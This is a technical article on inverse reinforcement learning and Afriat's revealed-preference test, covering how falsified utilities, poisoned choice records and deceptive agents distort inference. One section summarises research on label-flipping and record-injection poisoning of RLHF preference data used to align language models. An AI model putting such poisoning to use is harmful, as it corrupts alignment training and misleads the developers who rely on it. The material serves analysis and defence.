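# Corrupted utilities and malicious agents in inverse reinforcement learning from revealed preferences

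## Inferring what an agent wants from its choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's objective from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer fixes a reward and a program learns behaviour that earns a lot of it. In IRL, an observer starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, or more generally a utility function, which gives a higher number to options the agent prefers. Researchers use IRL to teach robots from human demonstrations, to explain what consumers buy and, in much of the work on adversaries, to guess the objective of an enemy's radar.

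The inference can fail because there is too little data or the model is poor. It can also fail because someone has falsified the choices or utilities it relies on, or because the agent acts to mislead the observer. The damage from this interference depends on how much the observer could have inferred without it, which is less than one might hope.

### Rewards in a Markov decision process

The classical version of the problem uses a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves among states, each action determines the probabilities of the next state, and each state has a reward. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) takes a policy (a rule that assigns an action to every state) and identifies all the rewards for which that policy is optimal.

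When there are finitely many states, the rewards that fit the agent's policy are those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Under a candidate reward, the value of a state is the discounted total reward the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its policy. The candidate fits if, in every state, the average value of the next state is at least as high under the agent's action as under any other. Values are linear in the rewards, so each comparison between the agent's action and an alternative is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards.

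A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of these inequalities, since it makes every policy equally good, and so do many less trivial rewards. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy and treat it as a key issue. Their heuristic remedy is to choose, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the others. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that they do this because a useful reward has to distinguish desired policies from undesired ones. This is a sensible preference, but it comes from the analyst and adds no evidence about the agent.

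### Probes, responses and Afriat's theorem

Economists studied a similar problem using consumers' purchases. In observation k, an observer sets a probe αₖ, a list of prices, and the agent gives a response βₖ, a list of the amounts it buys. The total cost αₖ·βₖ is the sum of each price times the amount bought. The agent is a utility maximiser if, in every observation, βₖ has the highest utility of all the bundles within the budget.

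Prices and purchases need not be literal. In *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2020), a drone's manoeuvres serve as prices for the radar that tracks it, and the resources the radar devotes to tracking serve as purchases.

An important assumption is that more of any good is always better. It implies that the agent spends its whole budget. It also excludes the constant utility function, which would otherwise explain any behaviour, just as the zero reward does in a Markov decision process.

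Ng and Russell start from a policy that is optimal for some reward, whereas the revealed-preference method first tests whether any utility function fits the choices and, if one does, returns the set of all that do. In Krishnamurthy (2025), *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, the observer also sets the probes instead of only watching, and the responses are continuous amounts instead of items from a finite menu. Krishnamurthy describes the approach as a generalisation of classical IRL. This seems to overstate it slightly, because the budget model has no counterpart to the states that link one decision to the next.

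The test goes back to Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, a discussion paper that reached a journal in 1967. To state it compactly, write

aₖₛ = αₖ·(βₛ − βₖ)

for the extra cost of response s over response k at the prices of observation k. If aₖₛ is negative, the agent could have had βₛ and kept some change, yet it took βₖ. For a finite record of choices, Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat’s Theorem*, state the result as an equivalence between these conditions:

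- Some utility function without satiation (there is always a slightly better bundle nearby) explains every choice.
- There are numbers φₖ and positive numbers λₖ such that φₛ ≤ φₖ + λₖaₖₛ for every pair of observations. These are Afriat's inequalities.
- The record satisfies the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP): if aᵢⱼ ≤ 0, aⱼₖ ≤ 0 and so on around a cycle back to i, then every one of these terms is exactly zero.
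- A continuous, concave, piecewise linear utility function, increasing in every good, explains every choice.

Given a solution of the inequalities, one such function is

Û(β) = minₖ { φₖ + λₖ αₖ·(β − βₖ) }.

The number φₖ is the utility of the bundle βₖ, and the multiplier λₖ is how much the agent values a little more money in observation k.

GARP rules out circular preferences. An agent that chose βᵢ when βⱼ was affordable likes βᵢ at least as much. If βⱼ was strictly cheaper, the agent likes βᵢ strictly more, since it could have afforded something slightly better than βⱼ. GARP forbids any chain of these comparisons that returns to its starting point and includes a strict preference. Afriat called this condition "cyclical consistency". Fostel and colleagues credit the current name to Varian's *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (1982), which showed how to test the data, recover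 preferences and forecast demand without assuming a particular formula for the utility. Standard algorithms can check either GARP or the inequalities.

### Why the inequalities hold, and why they suffice

Suppose the agent maximises a concave, differentiable utility U and buys some of every good. At the best affordable bundle an extra dollar must bring the same extra utility whichever good the agent spends it on, or the agent would shift its spending. So the gradient of U at βₖ is proportional to the prices:

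∇U(βₖ) = λₖαₖ, with λₖ > 0.

A concave function never rises above its tangent, which gives

U(β) ≤ U(βₖ) + ∇U(βₖ)·(β − βₖ)

for any bundle β. Put βₛ in place of β, replace the gradient with λₖαₖ, write φ for the utility levels, and Afriat's inequality is there. (If the agent buys none of some good, that good's marginal utility may fall below λₖ times its price. The inequality survives, because no other bundle can contain less than none of it.)

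Conversely, if the inequalities hold, each chosen bundle βₛ maximizes Û among the bundles the agent could have afforded in observation s. At βₛ, term s of the minimum in Û equals φₛ, and the inequalities keep all the other terms at or above φₛ, so Û(βₛ) = φₛ. Any other affordable bundle costs no more than βₛ did, so its term s is at most φₛ. Since Û is the minimum of the terms, its value at that bundle is also at most φₛ.

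The hard part of the theorem is proving that GARP alone guarantees a solution. Fostel and colleagues begin with the case in which no aₖₛ between different observations is zero. Some observation n must then have aₙⱼ > 0 for every other j. Otherwise every observation would have a negative term leading to another, and following these terms through a finite record would eventually produce a cycle that GARP forbids. They solve the inequalities for the other observations by induction, then add n by choosing φₙ no greater than any φᵢ + λᵢaᵢₙ, and λₙ large enough that φₙ + λₙaₙⱼ is at least φⱼ for every other j. If some aₙⱼ is zero, raising λₙ has no effect on that pair, so they handle such ties with a modified induction, and separately with linear programming duality.

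*Afriat's Theorem and Negative Cycles* (Teo and Vohra, 2003) clarifies the role of the multipliers by treating the observations as points in a network, where the edge from i to j has length aᵢⱼ. For fixed multipliers, suitable levels φ exist exactly when no cycle has a negative total length after each edge out of i is scaled by λᵢ. GARP is a weaker condition on the unscaled lengths. For example, a cycle of two edges with lengths 1 and −2 has a negative total but satisfies GARP, because one edge is positive. Tripling the multiplier on the positive edge raises the total to 3 − 2 = 1. If both edges were negative, the total would stay negative for any positive multipliers.

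### Two observations

Suppose we observe an agent twice, each time with an income of 6. At prices (1,2) it picks the bundle (4,1), and at prices (2,1) it picks (1,4).

| | Cost of (4,1) | Cost of (1,4) |
|---|---|---|
| At prices (1,2) | 6 (chosen) | 9 |
| At prices (2,1) | 9 | 6 (chosen) |

Each bundle costs 9 at the other prices, so a₁₂ and a₂₁ are both 3. The agent could never have afforded the bundle it passed over. Neither choice reveals anything about how the two bundles compare, no cycle arises, and the data are consistent. To solve Afriat's inequalities, set both utility levels to 0 and both multipliers to 1. Each inequality between the two observations becomes 0 ≤ 0 + 3, with a slack of 3. For a bundle with x of one good and y of the other, the reconstructed utility is

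Û(x, y) = min{ x + 2y − 6, 2x + y − 6 }.

It equals 0 at both chosen bundles, and no bundle within either budget does better.

An agent that maximises the smooth utility √x + √y would also choose exactly these bundles, and the rescaled version 4(√x + √y) − 12 has levels of 0 and multipliers of 1 there. The reconstruction Û matches this rescaled utility in value and slope at the two observed bundles but overstates it elsewhere. At (2,2), Û is 0 and the smooth utility is about −0.69. Even with the right levels and multipliers, an observer who relied on Û would think the agent indifferent between (2,2) and (4,1), when it prefers (4,1). Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) note more generally in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of reconstruction can at best match the utility's value and slope at the observed responses.

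By contrast, an agent might spend all its money on the more expensive good, picking (0,3) at prices (1,2) and (3,0) at prices (2,1). It also spends 6 each time, but each bundle would have cost 3 at the other prices. Both cost differences are −3, so the choices violate GARP, and no utility function in which more is better can explain them.

### How much the choices leave open

The inequalities for the consistent pair also hold with levels of 2 for (4,1) and 0 for (1,4), with both multipliers still at 1. The recovered utility then ranks (4,1) higher. Swapping the levels makes it rank (1,4) higher. These two utilities and the original all fit the data perfectly. Whenever every aₖₛ between different observations is positive, any ranking of the chosen bundles fits, which is why Fostel and colleagues caution against reading too much into a reconstructed utility.

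The data may leave the agent's preferences undetermined. Even if the data settled them completely, the utility numbers would be arbitrary, because any increasing transformation of a utility function leads to the same choices. For example, squaring √x + √y gives x + y + 2√(xy), which describes the same agent. Only the ranking is meaningful, and the choices may determine only part of it. Krishnamurthy concludes that a single best estimate, such as a least-squares fit, is not useful here, and that the proper output is the set of utilities that fit the data. Analysts often still want a single utility from this set, and Krishnamurthy lists several ways to choose one, such as taking the centre of the region of solutions or the solution with the largest margin. These are conventions, much like Ng and Russell's heuristic.

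Because utility levels can be renumbered, the theorem can also require concavity without further restricting the agent's choices. Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat’s Theorem and Samuelson’s ‘Eternal Darkness’*, consider an agent that chooses (4,1) at prices (1,2), (2,2) at prices (2,2), and (2,1) at prices (2,1), and suppose that it prefers the bundles in that order. Utility levels of 3/4, 1/2 and 0 satisfy Afriat's inequalities with suitable multipliers.

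Now try levels of 3, 1 and 0, which express the same ranking. When the agent chose (2,2), the better bundle cost 2 more and the worse one cost 2 less. The inequalities therefore require 3 ≤ 1 + 2λ and 0 ≤ 1 − 2λ, so λ would have to be at least 1 and at most 1/2. What defeats these levels is their spacing, which no concave function could produce. With finitely many observations and linear budgets one can always compress the numbers until a concave function fits, and so no such record can ever show that an agent's preferences lack a concave representation. (For curved budgets a version of the theorem still holds, but the reconstructed utility need not be concave.)

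If an agent maximises a known utility function that is not concave, the function's levels and multipliers can fail Afriat's inequalities, even though other levels and multipliers satisfy them. Krishnamurthy's remark that the true utility always satisfies the inequalities therefore needs the condition that the utility is concave.

An observer can still use the recovered set to predict the response to a new probe. The prediction is the set of bundles that would keep the whole record consistent with GARP. In the two-observation example, suppose the new prices are (1,1) and the income is 5. Both earlier bundles now cost exactly 5, so the agent must like whatever it picks at least as much as either of them. But if it bought more than 4 units of the first good, the new bundle would have cost less than 6 at prices (1,2), where the agent spent 6 on (4,1). It would then have to like (4,1) strictly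 more than the new bundle, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies to the second good, so the observer predicts that the agent will buy between 1 and 4 units of each. An agent that maximises √x + √y would buy 2.5 of each, which is within this range, but the observer could not have predicted that exact bundle.

### The feasibility margin and the gap between options

Work on adversaries needs a measure of how securely a particular utility function passes the test. Take a concave utility U, with its levels φₖ = U(βₖ) and the multipliers λₖ that come from its gradients. The feasibility margin of U is the smallest slack in Afriat's inequalities:

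margin = min over k ≠ s of ( φₖ + λₖaₖₛ − φₛ ).

The condition k ≠ s is needed because comparing an observation with itself always gives a slack of zero, so including those comparisons would make the margin zero for every utility that passes. Pattanayak and colleagues omit this condition and let their formula range over all pairs. The formula printed in Krishnamurthy's monograph gives the largest slack, although the accompanying text describes the smallest.

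In the two-observation example, the margin is 3 for levels of 0 and multipliers of 1. Pattanayak and colleagues regard a utility that passes with a large margin as a high-confidence estimate for the observer. But doubling a utility function doubles its levels and multipliers, which raises the margin from 3 to 6 even though the agent and the evidence are unchanged. Margins can therefore be compared only under a fixed normalisation, such as holding the average multiplier at 1. This removes only differences of scale, and a renumbering that stretches some parts of the utility more than others can still change the margin, as happened when the levels 3, 1 and 0 made a passing utility fail.

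The gap between two options, Û(A) − Û(B), is the difference in their recovered values. It measures how strongly the agent prefers A to B under the recovered utility, whereas the margin is defined for a utility function and the whole record of choices together. Like the margin, the gap doubles when the utility doubles, so it needs the same normalisation.

In the two-observation example with both multipliers at 1, the further apart a recovered utility places the two chosen bundles, the closer it comes to failing the test. The margin is 3 minus the size of the gap between the bundles' utility levels. Levels of 0 and 0 give a gap of 0 and a margin of 3, while levels of 2 and 0 give a gap of 2 and a margin of 1.

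## Who can falsify what

The two-observation example needed only two lists of prices and two purchases, and the calculation would also have run on invented ones. Whether this should worry an analyst depends on where the data came from. A threat model is a written statement of who might interfere with an inference, what they can change, what they know and what they want.

### Stating a threat model

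The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), classifies attacks on predictive machine learning by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For inference from choices, these headings translate into a short procedure:

1. List every input the inference relies on (probes, responses, budgets, any utility function it treats as known) and who produces, handles and stores each one.
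2. For each of these parties, state which inputs they could alter and how. Flipping a label, editing a purchase and adding an invented record are different powers.
3. Set a limit on how many records they could falsify, either as a number or as a contamination rate, which is the falsified share of all the records.
4. State what they can see before they act, including the true records and the analyst's method.
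5. State what they would count as success. Some adversaries want the analyst to recover a particular wrong objective, while others are content with any bad estimate.

For the fourth step, NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing, and grey-box if the attacker's knowledge is in between. White-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and the main reason to analyse them is to find out how a system performs in the worst case.

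The analyst should settle all this before running any test, because a failed test has several possible causes. Krishnamurthy points out that when measurements are noisy, a violation of Afriat's inequalities may come from the noise or from an agent that does not maximise any utility function. Tampering can also cause a violation, and an analyst who chooses among these causes after seeing the result can explain almost anything. The limit in the third step also has to leave some records out of the adversary's reach, because someone who can rewrite the whole record can replace it with the purchases of an imaginary utility maximiser, which will satisfy GARP.

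The answers differ a good deal depending on who does the falsifying:

| | False utility functions | Falsified choice records | Misleading agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Whoever supplies the functions | A third party with access to the records | The observed agent |
| Controls | Functions the learner takes as known | Labels, responses or whole records | Its own real choices |
| May know | How the learner uses the functions | Anything from one record to the full dataset and method | Its true objective, the probes, perhaps the test |
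| Records affected | Possibly all, through one false function | Usually a limited number or share | Possibly all, at a cost in performance |
| Goal | A particular wrong inference, or any | Often a particular policy | To hide its objective, or to pass for another type |
| Example | Radar | Paid annotators | Radar, security patrols |

### False utility functions

Since the learner is normally trying to find the utility function, it may seem odd that anyone could hand it a false one. But some methods take the utility as known and infer something else. In the radar example of Pattanayak and colleagues, an observer sends interference αₖ and the radar answers with a waveform βₖ. The radar wants the highest ratio of signal to interference plus noise,

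uₖ(β) = β′Qβ / (β′P(αₖ)β + ζ),

where the matrix Q determines the signal power, P(αₖ) the interference power, and ζ is the noise power. The observer knows this formula and uses it, together with the responses, to infer the limits on the radar's resources.

An adversary who got a false Q into the observer's software would corrupt the utility function in every observation (100 in the simulation) without changing any probe or response. The number of falsified records is therefore a poor measure of the adversary's budget here. A limit on how far the false functions can depart from the true ones would be better.

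Pattanayak and colleagues do not study this attack. Their observer controls the utility functions by choosing the interference, so it does not rely on an outside source for them. They do consider a radar that sees the functions with random noise, but this is an unintended error on the agent's side.

### Falsified choice records

Developers of language models often pay people to compare pairs of outputs. They fit a reward model, a function that gives the preferred outputs higher scores, and then train the language model to score well. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) considers a malicious annotator who can choose which output to label as better but cannot change the prompt or the outputs. The annotator tries to bring about a particular policy by flipping as few labels as possible. The target is a policy because here too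 different reward functions can lead to the same policy, for instance if they differ only by a bonus added equally to every possible answer to a prompt.

Kusaka and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the whole labelled dataset and can flip whichever labels are most useful. An ordinary annotator could see and falsify only the comparisons assigned to them. The attacker is also idealised because it can adjust the probability of each label continuously. If each comparison has a single label, a real attacker can only flip it or leave it alone. The attack is therefore a constructed worst case rather than a record of what some annotator did.

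An attacker that can only flip labels is more limited than one that can add records. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study an attacker that flips at most K labels in a fixed dataset and succeeds if the trained policy comes within a set distance of the target. This attacker can use only the comparisons already in the dataset, so some policies may be out of reach however many labels it flips. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) studies an attacker that has full knowledge of the environment and can add new records, using as few as possible.

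Flipping labels also contaminates a larger share of the data than adding the same number of false records. With 900 honest records, flipping 100 labels falsifies 11.1% of the data, while adding 100 false records falsifies 10% because the dataset grows to 1,000.

An attacker who adds records need not be a paid annotator. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) notes that feedback datasets typically come from a model's ordinary users, some of whom could poison the data. They might want the reward model to favour a demographic group, a political entity or an unscientific view. These are particular wrong objectives, but they are much less precise than an exact target policy.

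### Agents that mislead the observer

An agent can also mislead the observer through its actual behavior. The data are genuine in this case, so securing them against tampering does not help.

Krishnamurthy describes a radar designed to hide its utility function, because an enemy who knew the function could predict the radar's behaviour and jam it. The radar stays within its budget but chooses slightly suboptimal responses, so that its true utility only barely passes Afriat's test. This doesn't require the enemy to believe anything in particular.

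The calculation assumes a well-informed radar. It picks all its responses together, which means that it must know every probe in advance, and it must also know that the enemy relies on Afriat's test. A radar that meets the probes one at a time knows less than this. (The radar literature can confuse a reader here, since it is written from the radar's side and calls the observer the adversary.)

An agent facing security patrols has a reason to imitate another agent with particular payoffs. Analysts model patrols with Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and responds. The leader might be an agency that randomises its patrols, and the follower a smuggler whose payoffs the agency has to learn. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) considers a follower who knows that the leader is learning and imitates a follower with different payoffs.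 For instance, a smuggler who cares most about the north road might use the south road while the agency is watching, so that the patrols move south.

How well a follower can deceive the leader depends on which payoffs it is allowed to imitate. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) allows any payoffs, which gives the follower more options than if it had to imitate one of a known list of types. Stackelberg games have real applications in security, but both of these deceptions are theoretical, and there is no record of a smuggler trying either.

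The analyst may be unable to tell from the choices alone which case applies. Suppose that in the two-observation example the recorded purchase at prices (1,2) were (6,0) instead of (4,1). An intruder could have edited the record, or the agent could really have bought (6,0) to disguise its tastes. Both explanations produce the same data, so the analyst could distinguish them only by knowing who had access to the record.

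### Random and adversarial error

Honest records contain errors too. Krishnamurthy models noisy observation as

β̄ₖ = βₖ + εₖ,

where βₖ is the true response, β̄ₖ the observed one and εₖ the noise. The noise may be correlated between observations, but it has to be independent of the true responses, and the analyst needs its joint distribution in order to simulate it. An adversary who looks at a response before deciding how to change it breaks the independence. The analyst has no distribution to simulate either, unless the adversary's strategy happens to be known.

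Suppose annotators compare answers A and B 100 times and prefer A in 70 of them. If each label then has a 25% chance of flipping at random, A ends up with 60 votes on average. An analyst who knows the flip rate can undo this, because only a true share of 70% produces an expected 60%. The analyst can estimate the rate, for example by mixing in comparisons whose correct label is already known.

An adversary who sees the labels can flip 25 of the votes for A, which leaves A with 45 and makes B appear to win. Even an analyst who knows that up to 25 labels might be false can't tell which answer the annotators preferred, because the true count for A could be anywhere from 20 to 70. Planted comparisons may not help much, since an adversary who recognises them will leave them alone.

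Some adversaries cannot see the data. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) distinguishes an adaptive adversary, who inspects the sample and then alters a fixed share of it, from an oblivious one, who must decide beforehand which records to corrupt and how. In the example, an oblivious adversary could choose 25 comparisons in advance and label them all B. On average, 17.5 of those would have been votes for A, so A would keep 52.5, compared with 60 under random error and 45 under the adaptive adversary. In a still weaker version, named after the statistician Peter Huber, the adversary draws the corrupted records independently from a distribution of its choice. It may know the analyst's algorithm and tailor the distribution to it, even without seeing the data.

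How much an adaptive adversary gains over an oblivious one depends on what the analyst does with the data. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves a general equivalence between the two, but individual tests can still be more vulnerable to the adaptive adversary. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) gives an example in which a test accepts a series of fair coin tosses if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. With 10,000 tosses, the test accepts about 1% of the time. An adaptive adversary who can alter 1% of the tosses can change 100 of them, and reaching a multiple of 100 takes at most 50 changes, so it can almost always force acceptance. An oblivious adversary with the same budget barely affects the probability.

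Relying on the equivalence in a revealed-preference test would therefore be unwise. The definitions behind it concern independent draws from a single distribution, but an observer who sets new prices in every round gets responses to different problems. If someone could have read the record before altering it, it is safer to assume an adaptive adversary.

### Two meanings of "malicious"

So far, the malicious party has falsified data or acted deceptively. If the analyst has good reason to think the agent's preferences are stable, inconsistent choices are a warning sign that someone has tampered with the record.

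Failing GARP is not a very reliable sign of tampering. Krishnamurthy notes that a few mistaken choices by a human can make an entire dataset fail. A careful forgery can also pass. If an intruder changes (4,1) to (6,0) in the two-observation example, the agent still appears to spend 6 and the record still satisfies GARP. But the record now implies that the agent likes (6,0) at least as much as (4,1), which is false for an agent that maximises √x + √y.

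Krishnamurthy and Hoiles (2012), in *Afriat's Test for Detecting Malicious Agents*, use "malicious" in nearly the opposite way. They want to detect agents that deliberately try to avoid detection, and they assume that such agents maximise a utility function, so consistent choices should raise suspicion.

Krishnamurthy illustrates the idea with a field of sensors. In each observation, every agent chooses how far to stay from each sensor, and the probe sets the cost of moving away. A malicious agent's utility depends on avoiding detection and on where the other malicious agents are. A harmless agent has no preference about its position and chooses it uniformly at random.

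An analyst checking for tampering would suspect the pair (0,3) and (3,0), which violates GARP, but not the pair (4,1) and (1,4), which satisfies it. An analyst looking for malicious agents in the sensor field would worry about the second pair, because it could come from an agent with a purpose.

That second reading depends heavily on harmless agents having no purpose of their own. A delivery drone that saves fuel also maximises something, and its choices could be consistent. It is also easy to mistake random choices for purposeful ones, because a small number of random choices often looks consistent. At the two sets of prices in the example, an agent that picks a point uniformly at random on each budget line satisfies GARP eight times out of nine.

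## False utility functions given to the learner

A learner that treats the utility functions as known, like the observer in the radar example, uses them to infer the agent's constraint from its responses. A false utility function can distort the inferred constraint, and the data may still pass the learner's test.

### Recovering the constraint

In observation k the agent has a utility function uₖ, which the learner knows, and it picks the response βₖ. The learner assumes that the same cost function g applies every time, although the limit γₖ on the cost may change, so that βₖ maximises uₖ(β) subject to g(β) ≤ γₖ. Pattanayak and colleagues show that an increasing, continuous g of this kind exists exactly when there are positive numbers ḡₖ and λₖ such that, for every pair of observations,

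ḡₛ − ḡₖ ≥ λₖ ( uₖ(βₛ) − uₖ(βₖ) ).

The number ḡₖ is both the cost of the response βₖ and the recovered limit in observation k. If the agent would have preferred βₛ to βₖ in observation k, the right-hand side is positive, so βₛ must have cost more than βₖ. The test therefore uses the agent's preferences to infer what it could not afford, whereas Afriat's theorem infers preferences from what an agent could afford.

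When g is convex, each uₖ is concave and the agent takes some of everything, the inequalities follow from the first-order condition λₖ∇uₖ(βₖ) = ∇g(βₖ). Applying the tangent argument behind Afriat's inequalities to both functions gives

g(βₛ) − g(βₖ) ≥ λₖ∇uₖ(βₖ)·(βₛ − βₖ) ≥ λₖ ( uₖ(βₛ) − uₖ(βₖ) ).

Pattanayak and colleagues do without convexity by going through a version of GARP. (Their printed proof has a sign error in one inequality and carries it through, but correcting the sign gives the condition above.)

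From any solution, the learner can build the constraint

ĝ(β) = maxₖ { ḡₖ + λₖ ( uₖ(β) − uₖ(βₖ) ) }.

If ĝ(β) is at most ḡₖ, then so is term k of the maximum, and uₖ(β) is therefore no higher than uₖ(βₖ). This means no response within the recovered limit gives the agent higher utility than the one it chose. Krishnamurthy describes the reverse case, in which the learner knows a nonlinear budget function for each observation and builds the unknown utility as a minimum of those functions. Here the learner builds the constraint from the utility functions, so a false one becomes part of the recovered constraint.

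Even when the learner has the true utilities, more than one constraint can fit the data. *Inferring Linear Feasible Regions using Inverse Optimization* (2020) describes an extreme case from linear programming, where a single observed decision fits a region in which every constraint passes through that point and no other point is feasible. To avoid this, the analyst supplies a prior belief about the shape of the region and chooses the solution closest to it.

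### Two utilities, two responses

Suppose an agent maximises log x + a log y subject to x + y ≤ 2. It picks (1,1) when a = 1 and (0.5,1.5) when a = 3. The utility of (1,1) is 0 for every a, and the utility of (0.5,1.5) is about 0.405a − 0.693. So the agent prefers (0.5,1.5) to (1,1) when a is above about 1.71, and (1,1) when a is below that.

With the true values, the agent chose the response it preferred each time. The learner has no evidence that either response cost more, and the data pass the test with ḡ₁ = ḡ₂.

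Now suppose an intruder changes the learner's values of a to 2 and 6. Since 2 is above 1.71, it looks as though the agent would have preferred (0.5,1.5) in the first observation and could not afford it. In the second observation it got the response it preferred. The inequalities become

ḡ₂ − ḡ₁ ≥ 0.118λ₁ and ḡ₂ − ḡ₁ ≤ 1.740λ₂,

which are easy to satisfy together. One constraint that fits is x + 2y, with a limit of 3 in the first observation and 3.5 in the second. At these prices an agent with a = 2 would spend a third of its budget on x, which gives (1,1), and an agent with a = 6 would spend a seventh, which gives (0.5,1.5). The recovered price of y is twice the price of x, when the two prices are really equal.

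The formula for ĝ produces a curve instead of this straight line, but the curve has the same slope at both responses. For a utility of this form, the price of y relative to x at a response (x, y) must be a·x/y. With the false values, this price is 2 at both (1,1) and (0.5,1.5).

More observations would not expose the intruder. If the true constraint is px + qy, an agent with the true value a buys the two goods in the ratio y/x = ap/q. An agent with the value 2a facing the constraint px + 2qy would buy them in the same ratio. A learner given values that are all doubled can therefore explain any number of responses perfectly by doubling the price of y and adjusting the limits.

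If the intruder swaps the true values instead, so that the learner has 3 and then 1, the test fails because the two observations contradict each other. In the first, the agent seems to have preferred (0.5,1.5) but chosen (1,1), so (0.5,1.5) must cost more. In the second, it seems to have preferred (1,1) but chosen (0.5,1.5), so (1,1) must cost more.

An erratic falsehood can pass the test, as a uniform one does. If the doubled values are swapped, so that the learner has 6 and then 2, the data pass. Both values are above 1.71, so the agent seems to prefer (0.5,1.5) both times, and the learner infers only that it was too expensive the first time. With these two responses, a false pair fails the test only if the first value is above 1.71 and the second is below it.

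### What else the learner could know

With the pair 6 and 2, y would have to be six times as expensive as x at (1,1) but cheaper than x at (0.5,1.5), where the agent has more y and less x. No convex constraint behaves like this. Pattanayak and colleagues describe their reconstructed constraints as piecewise linear and convex, but this is guaranteed only if the utilities are linear. With logarithmic utilities, the maximum of the terms may not be convex, and the test does not rule this out.

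A learner who knows that the constraint is convex can use a stricter test. It replaces the difference in utilities with the middle expression in the derivation above:

ḡₛ − ḡₖ ≥ λₖ∇uₖ(βₖ)·(βₛ − βₖ).

The learner may also know that the limit was the same in both observations, so ḡ₁ and ḡ₂ must be equal. The table gives the result for several pairs of values, in the order the learner receives them.

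| Values of a | Original test | Same limit | Convex constraint | Convex and same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 (true) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 1.2, 3.6 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 2, 6 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 3, 1 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 6, 2 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 0.5, 4 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The doubled values pass the original test only because it allows the limits to differ. They fail if the learner knows that the limit was the same, but values exaggerated by 20% still pass unless the learner also knows that the constraint is convex.

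The last pair is false and erratic, yet it passes every version. It implies that y is half as expensive as x at (1,1) and a third more expensive than x at (0.5,1.5). A convex constraint allows this, because the relative price of y can rise as the agent takes more of it. A learner who knew the constraint was linear would reject this pair, since a linear constraint has the same price ratio at both responses.

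Outside information about the constraint protects the learner. One reliable price would reveal that the values had been doubled, but a thousand more responses would not if each came with a doubled value.

Some methods minimise a loss instead of giving a pass or fail. Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou (2025), in *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions*, take linear objectives as known and fit a region to pairs of inputs and decisions by minimising a training loss. They note that most work on inverse optimisation learns only the objective, because learning the constraints makes the training problem nonconvex. Minimising a loss produces some region even when the objectives contradict the decisions, so the analyst has to check whether the remaining loss is large. It may not be if the objectives are all false in the same way.

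### Harmless and harmful errors

Some errors in a utility function do not matter. If the learner receives 2uₖ instead of uₖ, halving λₖ restores every inequality and leaves the recovered constraint unchanged. Any increasing transformation of uₖ ranks the responses in the same order, so it cannot change a pass or fail result, but it can change the shape of the recovered constraint away from the responses.

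In the waveform example from the previous section, where the matrix Q determines the radar's signal power, an intruder who doubled every entry of Q would therefore achieve nothing. Raising one diagonal entry would work better, because it would make the corresponding part of the waveform look more valuable than it is. A learner who saw that the radar did not use that part more would infer that it had a high cost.

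A harmful error need not be malicious. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, apply the test to a radar that divides its beam among several targets. The radar's utility is the product of the beam intensities, each raised to a power αₖ(i), which is the precision (the inverse of the variance) with which the radar can predict the position of target i. The radar keeps the expression

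( Σᵢ β(i)ʳ )^(1/r)

below a limit that changes over time, and the observer wants to find the exponent r. In the simulation r is 2, and there are four targets and 50 observations.

The radar's best response makes β(i)ʳ proportional to αₖ(i). If two targets have precisions of 0.64 and 0.16, a radar with r = 2 directs twice as much intensity at the first as at the second. Now suppose the observer's software has stored the square roots of the precisions, 0.8 and 0.4, because someone confused variances with standard deviations. These have the same 2 to 1 ratio as the intensities, so the observer would conclude that r = 1. The radar would seem to have a limit on its total intensity, when the limit is on the sum of the squares. All 50 observations would be consistent with this conclusion, so the data would pass the test.

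### What a margin can guarantee

The feasibility margin offers some protection against errors of limited size. In the two-utility example, the true constraint x + y has level 2 in both observations, and its multipliers are 1 and 1/2. These values satisfy the two inequalities with slacks of 0.288 and 0.262. They still satisfy both if the false utilities misstate the difference in utility between the two responses by less than 0.288 in the first observation and 0.523 in the second (the slack divided by the multiplier).

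The 20% exaggeration changes the differences by only 0.081 and 0.243, so the true levels and multipliers still pass. This kind of guarantee holds however the errors arise, even if an adversary who has read all the data chooses them, as long as they stay within the bound.

However, a comfortable margin only guarantees that the data will pass the test for utility maximisation. The learner builds ĝ out of the false utility functions, so the recovered constraint can still be wrong. Here it makes y 1.2 times as expensive as x, even with the true levels and multipliers.

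### Noisy utility estimates

Random errors in the utilities might seem easier to handle. Pattanayak and colleagues do prove a bound for noisy utilities, which they present as a finite-sample result, but the noise is on the agent's side. Their agent is trying to hide its constraint by choosing responses that reduce the constraint's margin to a target. It needs the utility functions to calculate these responses and has only the estimates uₖ(β) + δₖ·β, where each δₖ is a Gaussian vector with mean zero and covariance Σ. The agent fails if the margin ends up at or above the target. For K observations the bound is

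P(failure) ≤ Φ( 2LΔC / √tr Σ )ᴷ.

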